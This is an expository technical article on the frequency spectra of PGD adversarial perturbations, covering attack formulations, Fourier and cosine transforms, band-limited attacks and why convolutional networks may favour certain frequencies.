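# The frequency spectrum of PGD adversarial perturbations and what it says about the robustness of different network designs

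## Adversarial attacks, image frequencies and how the two are measured together

An adversarial example is an input altered slightly to make a machine-learning model get it wrong. In an image, the alteration can be too faint for a person to see and still make a classifier mislabel an object it had identified correctly. Researchers call the alteration a perturbation and usually compute it with projected gradient descent (PGD), which changes the pixels in small steps, each in the direction that most increases the model's error.

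An adversarial perturbation is an image of the same size as the original. Some perturbations look like fine grain and others like soft blotches, often depending on the network under attack. A frequency spectrum measures how much of the perturbation's energy lies in coarse patterns and how much in fine ones. Since the late 2010s, researchers have used these spectra to argue about why some network designs withstand attacks better than others.

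### Budgets, PGD and AutoAttack

Write x for the image, with pixel values scaled to lie between 0 and 1, y for its correct label, and L for the loss, a number that is high when the model does badly. The attacker looks for the perturbation δ that raises the loss most without exceeding a size limit ε, the budget:

$$\max_{\|\delta\|_p \le \varepsilon} L(x+\delta,\, y)$$

Researchers usually measure the size of a perturbation with one of two norms. The ℓ∞ norm is the largest change to any single pixel value, so an ℓ∞ budget lets every pixel change a little. The ℓ2 norm is the Euclidean length of the perturbation (the square root of the sum of the squared changes), so an ℓ2 budget lets an attacker change a few pixels a lot and leave the rest alone. Common ℓ∞ budgets are 8/255 for the small images in CIFAR-10 and 4/255 for the larger ones in ImageNet, and *Expanding the Role of Diffusion Models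 for Robust Classifier Training* (Huang, Chen and Lin, 2026) still uses both. Image files store each colour value as a whole number from 0 to 255, so a budget of 8/255 lets each value change by at most 8.

PGD became the standard attack after Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, showed that runs from many random starting points end at very similar loss values. It usually starts at a random point inside the budget. At each step it computes the input gradient g, the derivative of the loss with respect to every pixel, takes a step of size α, and pulls the result back inside the budget (the projection, Π). Kouni, Perrakis and colleagues (2026), in *Frame the adversary*, write the update for both norms in one line, which in the notation used here is

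$$\delta_{k+1} = \Pi_\varepsilon\big(\delta_k + \alpha\, n(g_k)\big), \qquad n(g) = \begin{cases} \operatorname{sign}(g) & \text{for } \ell_\infty \\ g/\|g\|_2 & \text{for } \ell_2 \end{cases}$$

For ℓ∞, the projection clips every entry of δ to the range from −ε to ε. For ℓ2, it rescales δ to length ε if δ is longer than that. A final clipping keeps the pixels of x + δ between 0 and 1. Because the loss is approximately linear over a very short distance, each form of n(g) gives the direction of steepest increase under its own norm. The sign form ignores the gradient's magnitude, so a pixel with a tiny gradient moves as far as a pixel with a large one.

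The fast gradient sign method (FGSM) is the single-step form, δ = ε · sign(g). *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (2014) introduced it and demonstrated it on the image classifier GoogLeNet.

Both methods are white-box attacks because they need the target's gradients. In a transfer attack, the attacker computes the perturbation on one model and tries it on another, usually with less success. Mądry and colleagues tested both kinds of attack on a CIFAR-10 network that had undergone adversarial training, which means training on images perturbed afresh with PGD at every step. The network classified 46% of test images correctly under their strongest white-box attack and 64% under transfer attacks. These percentages are the network's robust accuracy, the share of inputs it classifies correctly under a stated attack and budget.

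A high robust accuracy can mean a strong model or a weak attack. Croce and Hein (2020), in *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks*, traced many inflated values to PGD's fixed step size and its use of the cross-entropy loss. The gradient of this loss, the usual one for training, rounds to zero when the model is extremely confident, which leaves the attack no direction to follow. Their remedy, AutoAttack, runs four attacks: two versions of PGD that adjust their own step size, one of them with a loss that does not depend on the scale of the model's outputs; FAB, which looks for the smallest perturbation that works; and Square Attack, which queries the model without using gradients. On more than 50 published models, AutoAttack gave a lower robust accuracy than the original papers in all but two cases, and for 13 models the drop exceeded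 10%.

AutoAttack is still the usual stronger test, but Scionis, Melis and colleagues (2026) object in *Adversarial Frontiers* that researchers run it at a single ε and that it doesn't show how well a better attack might do. When they moved ε away from the customary value, nearly every defence changed rank. Comparisons of architectures at a single ε therefore deserve some caution.

### Spatial frequency

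In a photograph of a zebra on grass under a pale sky, the change from bright sky to dark ground happens once from top to bottom, so it is a low spatial frequency. The stripes repeat perhaps twenty times across the frame, which is a higher frequency. Single blades of grass and hairs of the mane change from light to dark within a few pixels, so they are high frequencies. Blurring the photograph removes the grass blades first, then the stripes, and leaves the sky and ground almost unchanged.

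The unit of frequency is cycles per image, the number of times a pattern goes from light to dark and back across the full width. The finest pattern a pixel grid can hold alternates from one pixel to the next, so the highest frequency is 112 cycles for an image 224 pixels wide and 16 for one 32 pixels wide.

The discrete Fourier transform splits any image into such patterns. In the form that Chen, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Intriguing Frequency Interpretation of Adversarial Robustness for CNNs and ViTs*, use, applied here to one colour channel of a perturbation with M × N pixels, it reads

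$$F(u,v) = \sum_{m=0}^{M-1}\sum_{n=0}^{N-1} \delta(m,n)\, e^{-2\pi i\left(\frac{um}{M}+\frac{vn}{N}\right)}$$

where u and v count cycles in the two directions and |F(u,v)|² is the power at that frequency. Parseval's identity connects power to size:

$$\sum_{m,n} |\delta(m,n)|^2 = \frac{1}{MN}\sum_{u,v} |F(u,v)|^2$$

The left side is the squared ℓ2 norm of the perturbation, or its total energy. The energies at each frequency add up to this total, so we can say that a perturbation has 30% of its energy in some band. An ℓ2 budget caps the total energy. An ℓ∞ budget limits it less directly, but FGSM changes every pixel with a nonzero gradient by ε. Apart from clipping at the ends of the pixel range, its perturbations therefore have nearly the same total energy on every model and differ mainly in how that energy is divided among frequencies.

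Many attack papers use the discrete cosine transform (DCT) instead, because it works with real numbers only. For a row of N pixels, Maiya, Ehrlich and colleagues (2021), in *A Frequency Perspective of Adversarial Robustness*, define it as

$$D(\delta)[k] = \lambda_k \sum_{n=0}^{N-1} \delta_n \cos\frac{(2n+1)k\pi}{2N}, \qquad \lambda_0=\sqrt{\tfrac{1}{N}},\quad \lambda_{k>0}=\sqrt{\tfrac{2}{N}}$$

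The DCT transforms an image along its rows and then along its columns. With orthonormal scaling, Parseval's identity holds without the factor 1/MN. The cosine with index k completes k/2 cycles, so DCT index 32 corresponds to 16 cycles per image. This causes confusion when people compare papers.

Both transforms give a two-dimensional map that also records the direction of each pattern. Researchers mostly discard direction by grouping frequencies of equal radius r = √(u² + v²) into rings and plotting one value per ring, which gives the radially averaged spectrum. *Dissociating spatial frequency reliance from adversarial robustness advantages* (Shao, Ren and colleagues, 2026) averages the power over the three colour channels, collects it in rings, divides by the total, and cuts the frequency axis into octaves, bands whose upper end is twice the lower. Other papers rescale the axis. *Latent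 Transfer Attack* (2026), for example, plots frequency from 0 to 1, where 1 is the finest pattern the grid can hold.

The shape of a spectrum depends on whether one averages or sums the power within each ring, and Shao, Ren and colleagues describe their own step both ways. Outer rings contain many more frequencies than inner ones. Structureless noise has the same expected power at every frequency, so its spectrum is flat under averaging but climbs steeply under summing, with about 59% of all the energy between 56 and 112 cycles in a 224-pixel image and less than 0.1% below 3.5 cycles. A summed spectrum that rises towards high frequencies is therefore not evidence by itself that the attack favours them. It is safer to compare two models under the same procedure, as Shao, Ren and colleagues do to draw their main conclusions.

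### Three measurements

The simplest way to study attacks and frequencies together is to run ordinary PGD on many images, with no restriction on frequency, and compute the spectrum of the resulting perturbations. This shows the model's preferred band, the frequencies where an unrestricted attack puts most of its energy. Shao, Ren and colleagues did this for a family of ResNet-18 networks, using roughly 1,900 images per network and keeping only the perturbations that turned a correct answer into a wrong one. They reason that an attack with a limited budget should concentrate on the frequencies where the model is most sensitive, so they treat the spectrum as a profile of frequency reliance, the degree to which the model's output depends on each band. The profiles were consistent across other values of ε, ℓ2 budgets and FGSM, so they are not an accident of the settings. They could still be an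 effect of the method, since all these attacks follow the same input gradient.

A filtered attack asks which part of a finished perturbation does the damage. Shao, Shi and colleagues (2021), in *On the Adversarial Robustness of Vision Transformers*, compute a full PGD perturbation, transform it, multiply it by a mask M of zeros and ones that deletes the unwanted frequencies, and transform it back:

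$$\delta_{\text{filtered}} = D^{-1}\big(M \odot D(\delta_{\text{PGD}})\big)$$

Removing frequencies from a perturbation also removes energy. If the mask leaves 20% of the energy, the perturbation's ℓ2 norm falls to about 45% of its original value, by Parseval's identity. A filtered attack may therefore fail because the mask kept the wrong band, or just because the perturbation is too small.

Chen and colleagues filtered the whole attacked image instead of just the perturbation, so the filter also removed part of the image itself. As they let more high frequencies through, the accuracy of ordinary convolutional networks on CIFAR-10 first rose to around 40% and then fell to zero. The rise has to do with the image becoming sharper. To separate this effect from that of the perturbation, they put unattacked images through the same filter and built hybrid images that combined some frequencies from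 the attacked image with the rest from the clean one.

To find out whether a band contains any perturbation that works, one needs a band-limited attack. Here the mask sits inside the optimisation, so the attack can spend its budget on the permitted frequencies from the first step. *Low Frequency Adversarial Perturbation* (2018) is an early case; its method amounts to dropping the high DCT coefficients of the gradient. Sharma, Ding and Brubaker (2019), in *On the Effectiveness of Low Frequency Perturbations*, take the gradient of

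$$L\big(x + D^{-1}(M \odot D(\delta)),\, y\big)$$

and add a good control. They compare masks that keep low, middle, high or randomly chosen frequencies, each with the same number of coefficients. In one setting all four keep 18.3% of the total. A difference between masks then cannot come from the mere size of the space that the attack searches.

Maiya and colleagues point out a flaw in band-limited attacks under ℓ∞. PGD applies the sign operation after the mask, which creates frequencies outside the band, while the ℓ2 step stays inside it. Sharma and colleagues deal with this by applying the mask again at the end. Kouni and colleagues object more generally that most attacks of this type place the mask in the frequency domain and the budget in the pixel domain, so the finished perturbation does not solve any clearly stated problem. In practice, the attacks work well enough to prove that a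 band is vulnerable, but a failed attack is weaker evidence that the band is robust.

The three measurements can give different results for the same network because the frequencies PGD ends up perturbing may differ from those at which an attack could succeed.

### The networks and the datasets

Convolutional networks (CNNs) slide small learned filters, often 3 × 3 pixels, across the image, so each output of a layer depends only on a small neighbourhood. Between layers they shrink the grid of values by pooling (merging neighbouring values) or by moving the filter several pixels at a time. ResNet and VGG are the classic families, and ConvNeXt is newer and borrows design choices from transformers.

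A vision transformer (ViT) cuts the image into square patches, typically 16 × 16 pixels, and turns each patch into a vector. Its self-attention layers then update every vector with a weighted mixture of all the others, so distant parts of the image can interact from the first layer. Swin, a common variant, limits attention to local windows that shift from layer to layer, and hybrid designs put convolutional blocks before the attention layers.

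MLP-Mixer also starts from patches, but then alternates two kinds of fully connected layers instead of using attention or sliding filters. One kind mixes information between patches, and the other mixes the features within each patch. After training, the weights between patches are the same for every image, whereas a transformer computes them for each image.

Visual state space models, such as VMamba, scan the patches as a sequence along several directions and update a running state with each patch. Their computation grows linearly with the number of patches, while that of full self-attention grows quadratically. *Understanding Robustness of Visual State Space Models for Image Classification* (2024) reports that VMamba's outputs depend on a larger region of the image than Swin's do. *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Visual State Space Models* (2024) tests VMamba and the related MambaVision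 against band-limited attacks alongside the older designs.

Most of the evidence comes from four collections of labelled photographs.

| Dataset | Usual image size | Classes | Highest frequency along an axis | Common ℓ∞ budget |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 32 × 32 | 10 | 16 cycles | 8/255 |
| CIFAR-100 | 32 × 32 | 100 | 16 cycles | 8/255 |
| Tiny ImageNet | 64 × 64 | 200 | 32 cycles | 4/255 or 8/255 |
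| ImageNet | 224 × 224 | 1,000 | 112 cycles | 4/255 |

"Low" and "high" mean different frequencies in different rows. A pattern of 10 cycles per image lies in the upper half of the range on CIFAR-10 but in the bottom tenth on ImageNet. Sharma and colleagues used ImageNet pictures 299 pixels wide, and the narrowest low band they tested, the first 32 DCT indices in each direction, covers the same range of cycles per image as the entire spectrum of a CIFAR-10 image. Maiya and colleagues instead number the 64 patterns of an 8 × 8 pixel block and call 0 to 32 low and 33 to 63 high. Even the coarsest varying pattern in such a block makes 14 cycles across a 224-pixel image, but it makes only 2 across a 32-pixel one.

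Whether to measure frequency in cycles per image or cycles per pixel depends on the purpose. An object that fills half the frame does so at any resolution, so its outline keeps roughly the same number of cycles per image. A 3 × 3 filter spans three pixels in each direction at any image size, so the patterns it can detect depend on cycles per pixel.

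## How projected gradient descent comes to favour a frequency band

Each PGD step follows the input gradient, and the update rule doesn't refer to frequency, so any preference for coarse or fine patterns must come from the gradient or from how the attack then processes it. Researchers disagree about why a particular network's gradient has the spectrum it does, but they agree on how that spectrum passes to the perturbation.

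### One small step

For a very small perturbation δ, the loss changes almost linearly:

$$L(x+\delta,y)\approx L(x,y)+\sum_{m,n} g(m,n)\,\delta(m,n)$$

Here g is the input gradient. Among all perturbations of ℓ2 length ε, the one that points the same way as g makes the sum largest (this is the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality), which gives

$$\delta^*=\varepsilon\,\frac{g}{\|g\|_2},\qquad L(x+\delta^*,y)-L(x,y)\approx\varepsilon\,\|g\|_2$$

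The best small perturbation δ* is therefore the gradient g multiplied by a constant. Because the Fourier transform is linear, δ* has the same share of its power at each frequency as g does. If 30% of the gradient's power lies in some band, so does 30% of the perturbation's. The rise in loss depends only on the length of g, so gradients of equal length give the same rise whether their spectra are narrow or broad.

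Krishnamachari, Ng and Foo (2023), in *Fourier Sensitivity and Regularization of Computer Vision Models*, proved that the transformed gradient equals the gradient of the loss with respect to the image's own Fourier coefficients. The pixels can be written as x = A x_f, where x_f holds the coefficients and A is the inverse transform. By the chain rule, the gradient with respect to x_f is A*g, where g is the pixel gradient and A* is the conjugate transpose of A. If A is unitary, meaning that it preserves lengths, A* equals the inverse of A, which is the forward transform, so A*g is the transformed gradient. Its size at one frequency is therefore the rate at which the loss changes as that pattern in the image gets stronger or weaker.

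In *Toward Few-step Adversarial Training from a Frequency Perspective*, Wang, Cornelius and colleagues (2020) reached the same identity by starting from the attack. They rewrote PGD to take steps on the DCT coefficients and proved that this is ordinary pixel PGD with the raw gradient in place of its sign. On an adversarially trained CIFAR-10 network, the two versions left 45.67% and 45.66% accuracy after 20 steps, a difference that comes from rounding. Moving PGD into the frequency domain changes the attack only when the attacker also adds a mask or uses a different budget.

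Krishnamachari and colleagues checked the prediction on trained networks. They computed the gradient's spectrum, summed within rings, for 1,000 validation images per dataset, and the spectra of PGD perturbations closely resembled these gradient spectra. They also trained networks with a penalty on gradient energy outside a chosen third of the frequency range. When the penalty pushed a network's gradient towards the middle third, PGD perturbations against that network had their energy in the middle frequencies. They compared the spectra using plotted curves rather than a measure of agreement, and a match is expected because PGD follows the gradient. The results do show that the first-order argument holds at the perturbation budgets used in practice.

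The derivation assumes an ℓ2 budget, which counts energy at every frequency equally. Kouni and colleagues use a weighted budget, δᵀMδ ≤ ε². They build M from a Gabor frame, a set of overlapping wave patches that each cover a small region and a narrow range of frequencies. The best small step is then proportional to M⁻¹g. If the budget counts a frequency more heavily, the attack uses less of it, even on the same network, so the preferred band depends on the budget as well as the network.

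None of this explains why g has one spectrum rather than another. In convolutional networks, the small size of the filters is one candidate.

### An illustration with two bands

Suppose, as an invented example, that an image has 1,000 frequency coefficients, and the gradient has size 5 at 50 of them and size 1 at the other 950. The gradient's squared length is 50 × 25 + 950 × 1 = 2,200. The 50 strong coefficients receive 1,250/2,200, or 57%, of the perturbation's energy, although they make up only 5% of the spectrum.

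| Attack | Length of the perturbation | Rise in loss |
|---|---|---|
| Full attack | ε | 46.9ε |
| Attack optimised on the 50 strong coefficients | ε | 35.4ε |
| Attack optimised on the 950 weak coefficients | ε | 30.8ε |
| Full attack, keeping only the 50 | 0.75ε | 26.7ε |
| Full attack, keeping only the 950 | 0.66ε | 20.3ε |

The filtered attacks do worse because they keep only the part of the budget that the full attack used in their band. If a band holds a share s of the gradient's energy, the band-limited attack achieves √s of the full rise in loss and the filtered attack achieves s. The relative gap is widest for weak bands. With s = 0.05, the band-limited attack achieves 22% of the full rise and the filtered attack 5%.

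Suppose that the classifier makes a mistake once the loss has risen by 25ε. The full attack succeeds, and so does keeping only the 50 strong coefficients, but removing those coefficients makes the attack fail. An attack optimised on the other 950 coefficients raises the loss by 30.8ε, so it also fools the network. A researcher who stopped after the first three tests would wrongly conclude that the network is vulnerable only in the narrow band. Rescaling the perturbation without the strong coefficients back to length ε would have revealed the error, at least while the loss stays linear.

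*Same Answer, Different Representations* (2026) reports a real case in which either of two frequency bands works. Its ℓ∞ attacks on vision-language models, which take images and text together, use a budget of 8/255 and project the perturbation into the permitted band after every step. On 400 samples, unrestricted PGD succeeded 81% of the time, the low-frequency version 79% and the high-frequency version 82%. The restricted attacks differed from the unrestricted one by at most nine samples, which could easily be chance. The restriction matters less here than in the invented example because success depends only on whether the loss has risen far enough, and at this budget each band alone was usually sufficient.

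### Repeated steps

Apart from its random start and the projections, an ℓ2 PGD perturbation is a weighted sum of the gradients along the attack's path. The contributions at a given frequency add up if the gradient's coefficient there keeps its sign, and cancel if the sign flips. Over ten equal steps, a constant coefficient builds up ten units, while one with random signs builds up about three, which is a tenth of the energy. Repeated steps should therefore favour frequencies at which the gradient is stable around the image, and the gradient at the clean image doesn't always predict these frequencies.

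Roth, Kilcher and Hofmann (2019), in *Adversarial Training is a Form of Data-dependent Operator Norm Regularization*, showed that PGD can act as the power method, a standard algorithm for finding the input direction that a matrix amplifies most. Let J be the Jacobian, the matrix of derivatives of the network's outputs with respect to the pixels. If the attack tries to move the outputs as far as possible from their clean values, and the network is linear nearby, then it maximises ‖Jδ‖₂, where δ is the perturbation. The gradient of this distance is proportional to JᵀJδ, so with a very large step size, each step effectively multiplies δ by JᵀJ and rescales it. If the network amplifies one pattern twice as much as another, each step raises the ratio of their amplitudes fourfold, and three steps raise it 64-fold. Where these directions correspond to particular frequencies, the spectrum gets narrower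 with every step.

The theorem assumes a perturbation budget so small that the network is exactly linear within it, an infinite step size, and a loss that measures distance between outputs. Ordinary PGD mostly uses the cross-entropy loss. For a locally linear network, the gradient of this loss is a mixture of one fixed gradient per class, weighted by the predicted probabilities, and more steps can only change the weights. As one wrong class takes over, the mixture tends towards the gradient of that class's output minus the correct class's. The spectrum may drift a little, but there is no reason to expect it to collapse onto a single pattern.

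Roth and colleagues also tested ten-step attacks on a seven-layer convolutional network trained on CIFAR-10. The perturbations lined up strongly with the directions that the network amplifies most, and less with the others. They think this explains why training against one-step attacks gives poor protection against iterative ones, since a single gradient is not generally a good estimate of the most amplified direction. They also found that the linear approximation held well across the whole training budget for adversarially trained networks. It failed much sooner for normally trained networks, where large amplification appeared close to the image. The clean gradient's spectrum should therefore be a better guide to the attack on an adversarially trained network than on a normally trained one.

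*A Mimetic Detector for Adversarial Image Perturbations* (Corbino, 2026) compares one-step FGSM with 20-step PGD on SqueezeNet, a small convolutional network, using a single photograph of peppers and an ℓ∞ budget of 16/255. It measures the energy of pixel-to-pixel changes divided by the energy of the image, a ratio that grows with fine detail. FGSM raised this ratio to between 4.1 and 5.0 times its clean value, and PGD raised it to between 1.9 and 2.2 times, although PGD fooled the network with far more confidence. A smooth perturbation of equal amplitude left the ratio within 1% of its clean value.

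This gap may reflect a difference in total energy rather than a shift towards lower frequencies from iterating. PGD often reverses direction at a pixel and leaves it short of ±ε, so its perturbation has less energy overall than FGSM's. If it had about 30% of FGSM's energy, that alone would produce the gap without any difference in spectrum. Corbino gives no total energies, and one image on one network is too little evidence to decide between the two explanations.

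### Projection and clipping

The ℓ2 projection scales the whole perturbation by a single factor, so it does not change the shape of the spectrum. The ℓ∞ projection clips each pixel of the perturbation separately at ±ε, a nonlinear operation that creates new frequencies.

The effect of the final clipping depends on the image. If a fine pattern alternates between +ε and −ε over a pure white region, clipping makes it alternate between 0 and −ε, because white pixels can't get any brighter. Half the pattern's energy is lost, a quarter stays in the fine pattern, and a quarter becomes a uniform darkening, which is low-frequency. The effect is small in most photographs because few of their pixels are at the extremes, but pictures with blown-out skies or plain white backgrounds could show some low-frequency energy that comes from clipping rather than from the network.

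### The sign step

Under an ℓ∞ budget, the best small perturbation is the FGSM one, ε·sign(g), so even in the simplest case the perturbation has the spectrum of the gradient's sign rather than of the gradient.

Taking the sign of a gradient can add frequencies that the gradient itself lacks. The sign of a sine wave, for example, is a square wave of the same frequency. Its Fourier series has 8/π², or 81%, of the power at that frequency, 9% at three times that frequency, 3% at five times, and the rest at higher odd multiples. A gradient that consisted of a single pattern at 5 cycles per image would therefore give a perturbation with extra energy at 15, 25 and 35 cycles. On a small pixel grid, the multiples soon exceed the highest frequency available and fold back to lower ones. In a 32-pixel image, where the limit is 16 cycles, the third multiple of a 6-cycle pattern appears at 14 cycles and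 the fifth at 2, which is below the original frequency.

Cheng, Song and colleagues (2021), in *Fast Gradient Non-sign Methods*, give a formula for the angle θ between a gradient with D nonzero entries and its sign:

$$\cos\theta=\frac{\|g\|_1}{\sqrt{D}\,\|g\|_2}$$

The squared cosine between the gradient and its sign is the share of the sign step's energy that is a scaled copy of the gradient. This share is 81% for a sine wave, 64% if the gradient's entries follow a normal distribution, and 50% if they follow a Laplace distribution, in which a few entries are much larger than the rest. The rest of the energy is distortion, which tends to spread over a wider range of frequencies than the gradient does. This spreading should be easiest to see when the gradient is concentrated at low frequencies, because most of the distortion then falls at higher frequencies.

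Maiya and colleagues found that the sign function leaks energy from low frequencies to high in band-limited ℓ∞ attacks, but they kept it so that their method would work with AutoAttack. They also repeated their measurements with ℓ2 attacks on normally trained ResNet-18 networks and saw the same pattern across datasets as with ℓ∞ attacks. However, they measured the gradient at the attacked image, so their results show that the gradients are similar under both attacks, but not how much energy the sign function adds to the perturbation. The agreement between the ℓ∞ and ℓ2 profiles of Shao, Ren and colleagues is better evidence of the sign function's effect. It seems to add a tail to the spectrum without moving its peak.

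Researchers have asked whether PGD needs the sign function at all. *Adaptive Perturbation for Adversarial Attack* (2021) points out that in two dimensions the function allows steps in only eight directions. Wang and colleagues found that it weakens the attack mainly in the first few steps. Against their adversarially trained network, one signed step of the full budget left 62.7% accuracy, while one unsigned step left 56.8%. By the twentieth step, both versions left accuracy within half a percentage point of 46%.

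Simply deleting the sign operation can even weaken the attack. In *Rethinking PGD Attack*, Yang, Chen and colleagues (2023) traced this to the projection, which clips the perturbation to ±ε at each step and so discards the magnitudes that the raw gradient was supposed to preserve. They instead keep an unclipped copy of the perturbation, add each raw gradient to it, and clip only when feeding the image to the network. The table shows results for seven steps against an adversarially trained CIFAR-10 network with a budget of 8/255.

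| Version of PGD | Accuracy left after 1 step | After 7 steps | Pixels at ±ε after 7 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Signed gradient | 65.5% | 43.2% | 86.9% |
| Raw gradient, clipped at every step | 58.7% | 44.5% | 59.1% |
| Raw gradient with an unclipped copy | 55.7% | 42.9% | 70.6% |

Across 19 combinations of network, dataset and budget, the third version lowered accuracy by at most about 1.2 points more than signed PGD. More important for the spectrum, 59% to 71% of the pixels still end up at the limit without the sign function (last column), because the ℓ∞ budget itself pushes them there. An ℓ∞ perturbation is therefore close to a two-valued image with or without the sign function, so dropping the sign removes only part of the distortion.

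The distortion from taking the gradient's sign seems to matter more in transfer attacks. Cheng and colleagues replaced the sign with the raw gradient, rescaled to the length of the signed step. Untargeted attacks on networks whose gradients they did not use improved by 9.5% on average and by up to 27.5%.

### Do attacks use the frequencies that a network needs?

The gradient measures how the loss responds to a slight change in the amount of a frequency in the image. Removing that frequency is a much larger change, and its effect on the loss is roughly the gradient at that frequency times the amount the image contains. Natural images have far more energy at low frequencies than at high ones, so a network can depend heavily on low frequencies and still have its steepest gradient at high ones. An attack therefore may not use the same frequencies that the network needs to recognise the image.

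Basile, Karantzas and colleagues (2023), in *Frequency maps reveal the correlation between Adversarial Attacks and Implicit Bias*, looked for a connection image by image. They took a trained classifier, froze it, and placed a filter in front of it. The filter transforms the image, multiplies each frequency by a learned number between 0 and 1, and transforms it back:

$$x_F=\mathrm{Re}\big(\mathcal{F}^{-1}(M\odot\mathcal{F}x)\big)$$

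For each correctly classified image, they trained the map M to preserve the correct label, with a penalty on the sum of its entries that pushed as many as possible towards zero. The resulting essential frequency map marks the frequencies the network needs to classify the image correctly. They then attacked the image and trained a second map on the attacked version to preserve the wrong label. This adversarial frequency map marks the frequencies needed to keep the attack working. They used three ℓ∞ attacks: PGD with a budget of 8/255, and two methods that look for the smallest successful perturbation, DeepFool and Fast Minimum Norm. The datasets were CIFAR-10 and Imagenette, a ten-class subset of ImageNet.

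The comparison of the two sets of maps used three measures. SVCCA detects linear relations between two datasets after reducing their dimension. Cosine similarity compares the two maps of each image directly. Intrinsic dimension correlation also detects nonlinear relations. It estimates how many variables are needed to describe each set of maps separately and both sets together. If the sets are related, describing them together takes fewer variables than the sum of the separate estimates.

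| Network | Dataset | SVCCA | Cosine similarity (mean ± standard deviation) | Intrinsic dimension correlation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-20 | CIFAR-10 | 0.30 | 0.49 ± 0.28 | 0.60 |
| ResNet-18 | Imagenette | 0.19 | 0.60 ± 0.16 | 0.62 |
| ViT-B/16 | Imagenette | 0.23 | 0.53 ± 0.20 | 0.58 |

The other two attacks gave intrinsic dimension correlations between 0.56 and 0.66, all with a p-value of 0.01. The relation does not appear to depend on a large perturbation. On ResNet-20 the correlation was 0.59 for a PGD budget of 1/255, which fooled the network on 69% of images, and 0.53 for 3/255, which fooled it on nearly all of them.

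Basile and colleagues conclude that the frequencies a network relies on are highly correlated with those that attacks target. The linear measure of correlation was low throughout, so this conclusion rests mainly on the nonlinear one. The cosine similarities look substantial, but the frequency maps have no negative entries, so even unrelated maps can't have a similarity below zero. The similarities also varied enormously from image to image on CIFAR-10.

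A more serious difficulty is that both maps filter nearly the same picture for the same network. PGD changes each pixel by at most 8/255, so some of the agreement between the maps could come from the image content they share. The p-values show only that the maps are related. A second map trained on the same image with harmless noise of equal size would have been a useful control. The study also doesn't identify which band the maps favour. Its results support the view that attacks and recognition draw on related frequencies in each image, but they don't show that the attack favours the band the network needs most.

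Basile and colleagues used the maps as a defence. They trained a single map per class, partly on attacked images that the network had misclassified as that class. At test time, the map for the network's first prediction filters the image, and the network then classifies the filtered image. With maps trained on PGD attacks, ResNet-20's accuracy under PGD rose from 0% to 54%, while its accuracy on clean images fell from 92% to 74%. The attacks targeted the network without the maps, and Basile and colleagues acknowledge that an attacker who had the maps could compute new perturbations against the whole system.

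## The view that local convolutions push attacks towards high frequencies

Some researchers think that the small, reused filters of convolutional networks are a main reason why PGD perturbations against them contain so much fine detail. The mathematics behind this view is sound for Fourier patterns in general. Good experiments support the further claim that small filters favour high frequencies in particular, but the proof of that claim doesn't work.

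### Convolutional networks and single waves

If a filter slides across a pure wave, and the image wraps around at its edges, the filter can strengthen, weaken or shift the wave but can't change its frequency. Tsuzuku and Sato (2018) used this fact in *On the Structural Sensitivity of Deep Convolutional Networks* to study a stack of convolutional layers with stride 1 and no activation functions. They proved that a single wave, with some weighting of the colour channels, is always among the input patterns that the stack amplifies most. Skip connections and test-time normalisation don't change this. If a layer has a larger stride, the pattern becomes a mixture of a few waves. Roth and colleagues showed that PGD can act like the power method, so it should move towards these waves.

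The proof covers only the hidden layers. A classifier usually ends in a dense layer, and the loss gradient is that layer's weights passed back through the convolutions, so the gradient can be a mixture of many waves. The proof also doesn't determine the frequency of the most amplified wave.

Tsuzuku and Sato tested networks with activation functions. They added one wave at a time to a batch of images and recorded the fool ratio, the share of images whose predicted class changed, then repeated this for every frequency to make a heat map for each network. With an ℓ∞ budget of 10/255 on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, a VGG and a wide ResNet had fool ratios of about 90% to 99% at some frequencies. Changing a single pixel by the full range of values changed almost no predictions. On ImageNet, one fixed wave at 10/255 changed between 35% and 50% of the predictions of four different networks, compared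 with 8% to 12% for random noise.

They repeated the test on a multilayer perceptron (MLP) with two hidden layers of 1,000 units, where every pixel has its own weights. On most datasets, its heat map had no sensitive spots. This is the most direct evidence that convolution makes a network sensitive to waves, but MLPs are also worse at classifying photographs, so the networks differ in more than the type of layer.

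On ImageNet, the sensitive frequencies were mostly in the middle of the range, and the networks resisted high-frequency waves fairly well. On the smaller datasets, FGSM perturbations had most of their energy at the frequencies that were sensitive in the heat maps. The sensitive frequencies were often not high, and Tsuzuku and Sato call it a "common myth" that adversarial perturbations tend to be high-frequency.

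The sensitive frequencies form patches in the heat maps instead of isolated points. In an experiment to find out why, single layers with 3 × 3 filters were trained to respond as strongly as possible to one chosen wave. Each layer also responded to waves of similar frequency, because a small filter has too few weights to pick out one frequency exactly.

### Training favours predictors with few frequencies

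Many classifiers can fit the same training data, and the network design influences which one gradient descent finds. Researchers call this preference the implicit bias. In *Implicit Bias of Gradient Descent on Linear Convolutional Networks*, Gunasekar, Lee and colleagues (2018) worked it out for networks without activation functions, which compute ⟨β, x⟩ for an image x, where the vector β is the linear predictor. They compared fully connected networks with networks that have L − 1 convolutional layers and a dense last layer. The convolutional filters were full-width, meaning as wide as the image. Both designs can represent every linear classifier, so any difference between the results comes from training.

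Fully connected networks of any depth converge to the predictor with the smallest ℓ2 norm that still classifies every training example with a fixed margin. The convolutional networks instead tend towards a solution of

$$\min_\beta \|\hat\beta\|_{2/L}\quad\text{subject to}\quad y_n\langle\beta,x_n\rangle\ge 1 \text{ for every example } n$$

where β̂ is the Fourier transform of β, and y_n is +1 or −1 depending on the class. The reason is that convolution becomes multiplication in the frequency domain, so each coefficient β̂[d] is the product of the coefficients ŵ_l[d] of the L layers. Training favours the smallest total squared weight, Σ‖w_l‖². The cheapest way to build a given product is to divide it equally among the layers, which costs

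$$\sum_{l=1}^{L}\|w_l\|_2^2 = L\sum_d|\hat\beta[d]|^{2/L}$$

A predictor made of one wave can have the same ℓ2 norm as one that spreads its energy equally over 100 waves. In a two-layer convolutional network, the penalty on the spread-out predictor is 10 times as large as on the single wave. With four layers, it is 32 times as large. Deeper networks therefore favour sparse spectra more strongly.

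Gunasekar and colleagues assume that the classes are linearly separable, that the loss goes to zero and that the weights settle into a fixed direction. For more than two layers, they prove convergence only to a stationary point of the problem, which may not be its best solution. *A Unifying View on Implicit Bias in Training Linear Neural Networks* (Yun, Krishnan and Mobahi, 2020) recovers the result with fewer assumptions about convergence.

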